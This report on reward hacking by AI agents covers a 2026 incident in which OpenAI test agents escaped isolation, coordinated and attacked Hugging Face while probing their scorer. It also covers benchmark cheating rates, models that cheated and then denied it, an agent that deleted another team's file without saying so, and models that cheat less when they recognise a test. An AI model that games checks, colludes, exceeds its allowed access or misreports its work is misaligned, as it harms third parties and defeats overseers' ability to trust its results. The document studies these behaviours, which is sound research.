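In July 2026, agents in a test at OpenAI broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had to exploit weaknesses in software, and an automatic scorer judged whether they had succeeded. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

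The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) explains that many already had the answers by unauthorised means. They expected OpenAI's scorer to check how they had obtained the answers and looked for ways to defeat that check, although the scorer did not make one.

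METR found that some agents risked their own scores to gather information for the group, which an agent concerned only with its own score should not do. Some of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, in which case they had little to lose. METR's account of their motives is provisional because it rests largely on about 1,300 long transcripts, which METR had to rely heavily on AI to analyse.

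The incident happened during a test, but there is some evidence about the earlier training. Willison (2026), a software developer, noticed that OpenAI's timeline started with a training run in May, and suspected that training on checkable results was key to what went wrong. OpenAI's investigation gives this some support. During training, its models became more likely to probe their surroundings for weaknesses and use tools in unexpected ways. Models that had completed a task after using an earlier message board also became more likely to take part in a later one.

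One would expect these changes if the reward had reinforced the behaviour, but they are weaker evidence than Anthropic's experiment because they come from looking back at training rather than from changing the reward or the prompt. METR could not check them because the earlier training incidents were outside the scope of its investigation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes reward hacking as a common problem in both training and evaluations. The company says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed but that some can slip through, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

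### How much the newest models cheat

In December 2026, news sites reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, the agent must free up space in storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The test therefore covers harmful ways of completing a task as well as tampering with a score.

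The table combines figures from Gray Swan with those that Faisal and InternetUA report from the same test:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
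| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven lowest rates. The table compares developers, so it doesn't show how much each company's models have improved since o3. Rates from different tests are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the tasks. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, an older Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never cheated, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate of the 13 models, at 13.9%.

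Other 2026 tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models were less reassuring. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five of the models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, one of the five. These models were older than the best ones in Gray Swan's table, and the tasks required hacking skills, which may have made a forbidden shortcut seem closer to what the task required.

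A model may also cheat less because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed models in an environment designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding a line to the start of the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave, reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

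The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than other models across all the environments, averaging about 10%, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But in some runs where peralice at first thought the model was honest, it had misreported the numbers its own code used. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers cannot train on them, but a model can still guess that it is being tested.

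METR anticipated part of this problem in 2025. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they also reward any cheating that the monitor misses. METR therefore suggested using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and then fixing them, which removes the reward for the cheating whether or not anyone would have caught it.

Gray Swan tested finished models, so its results do not show which of these methods the developers used or what they rewarded. OpenAI and Anthropic may have fixed more of the flaws in their training tasks or trained more against cheating, and their models may also be better at recognising tests. To help separate these explanations, researchers could compare versions of one model that differ only in their training rewards, using tests that the models cannot easily recognise.
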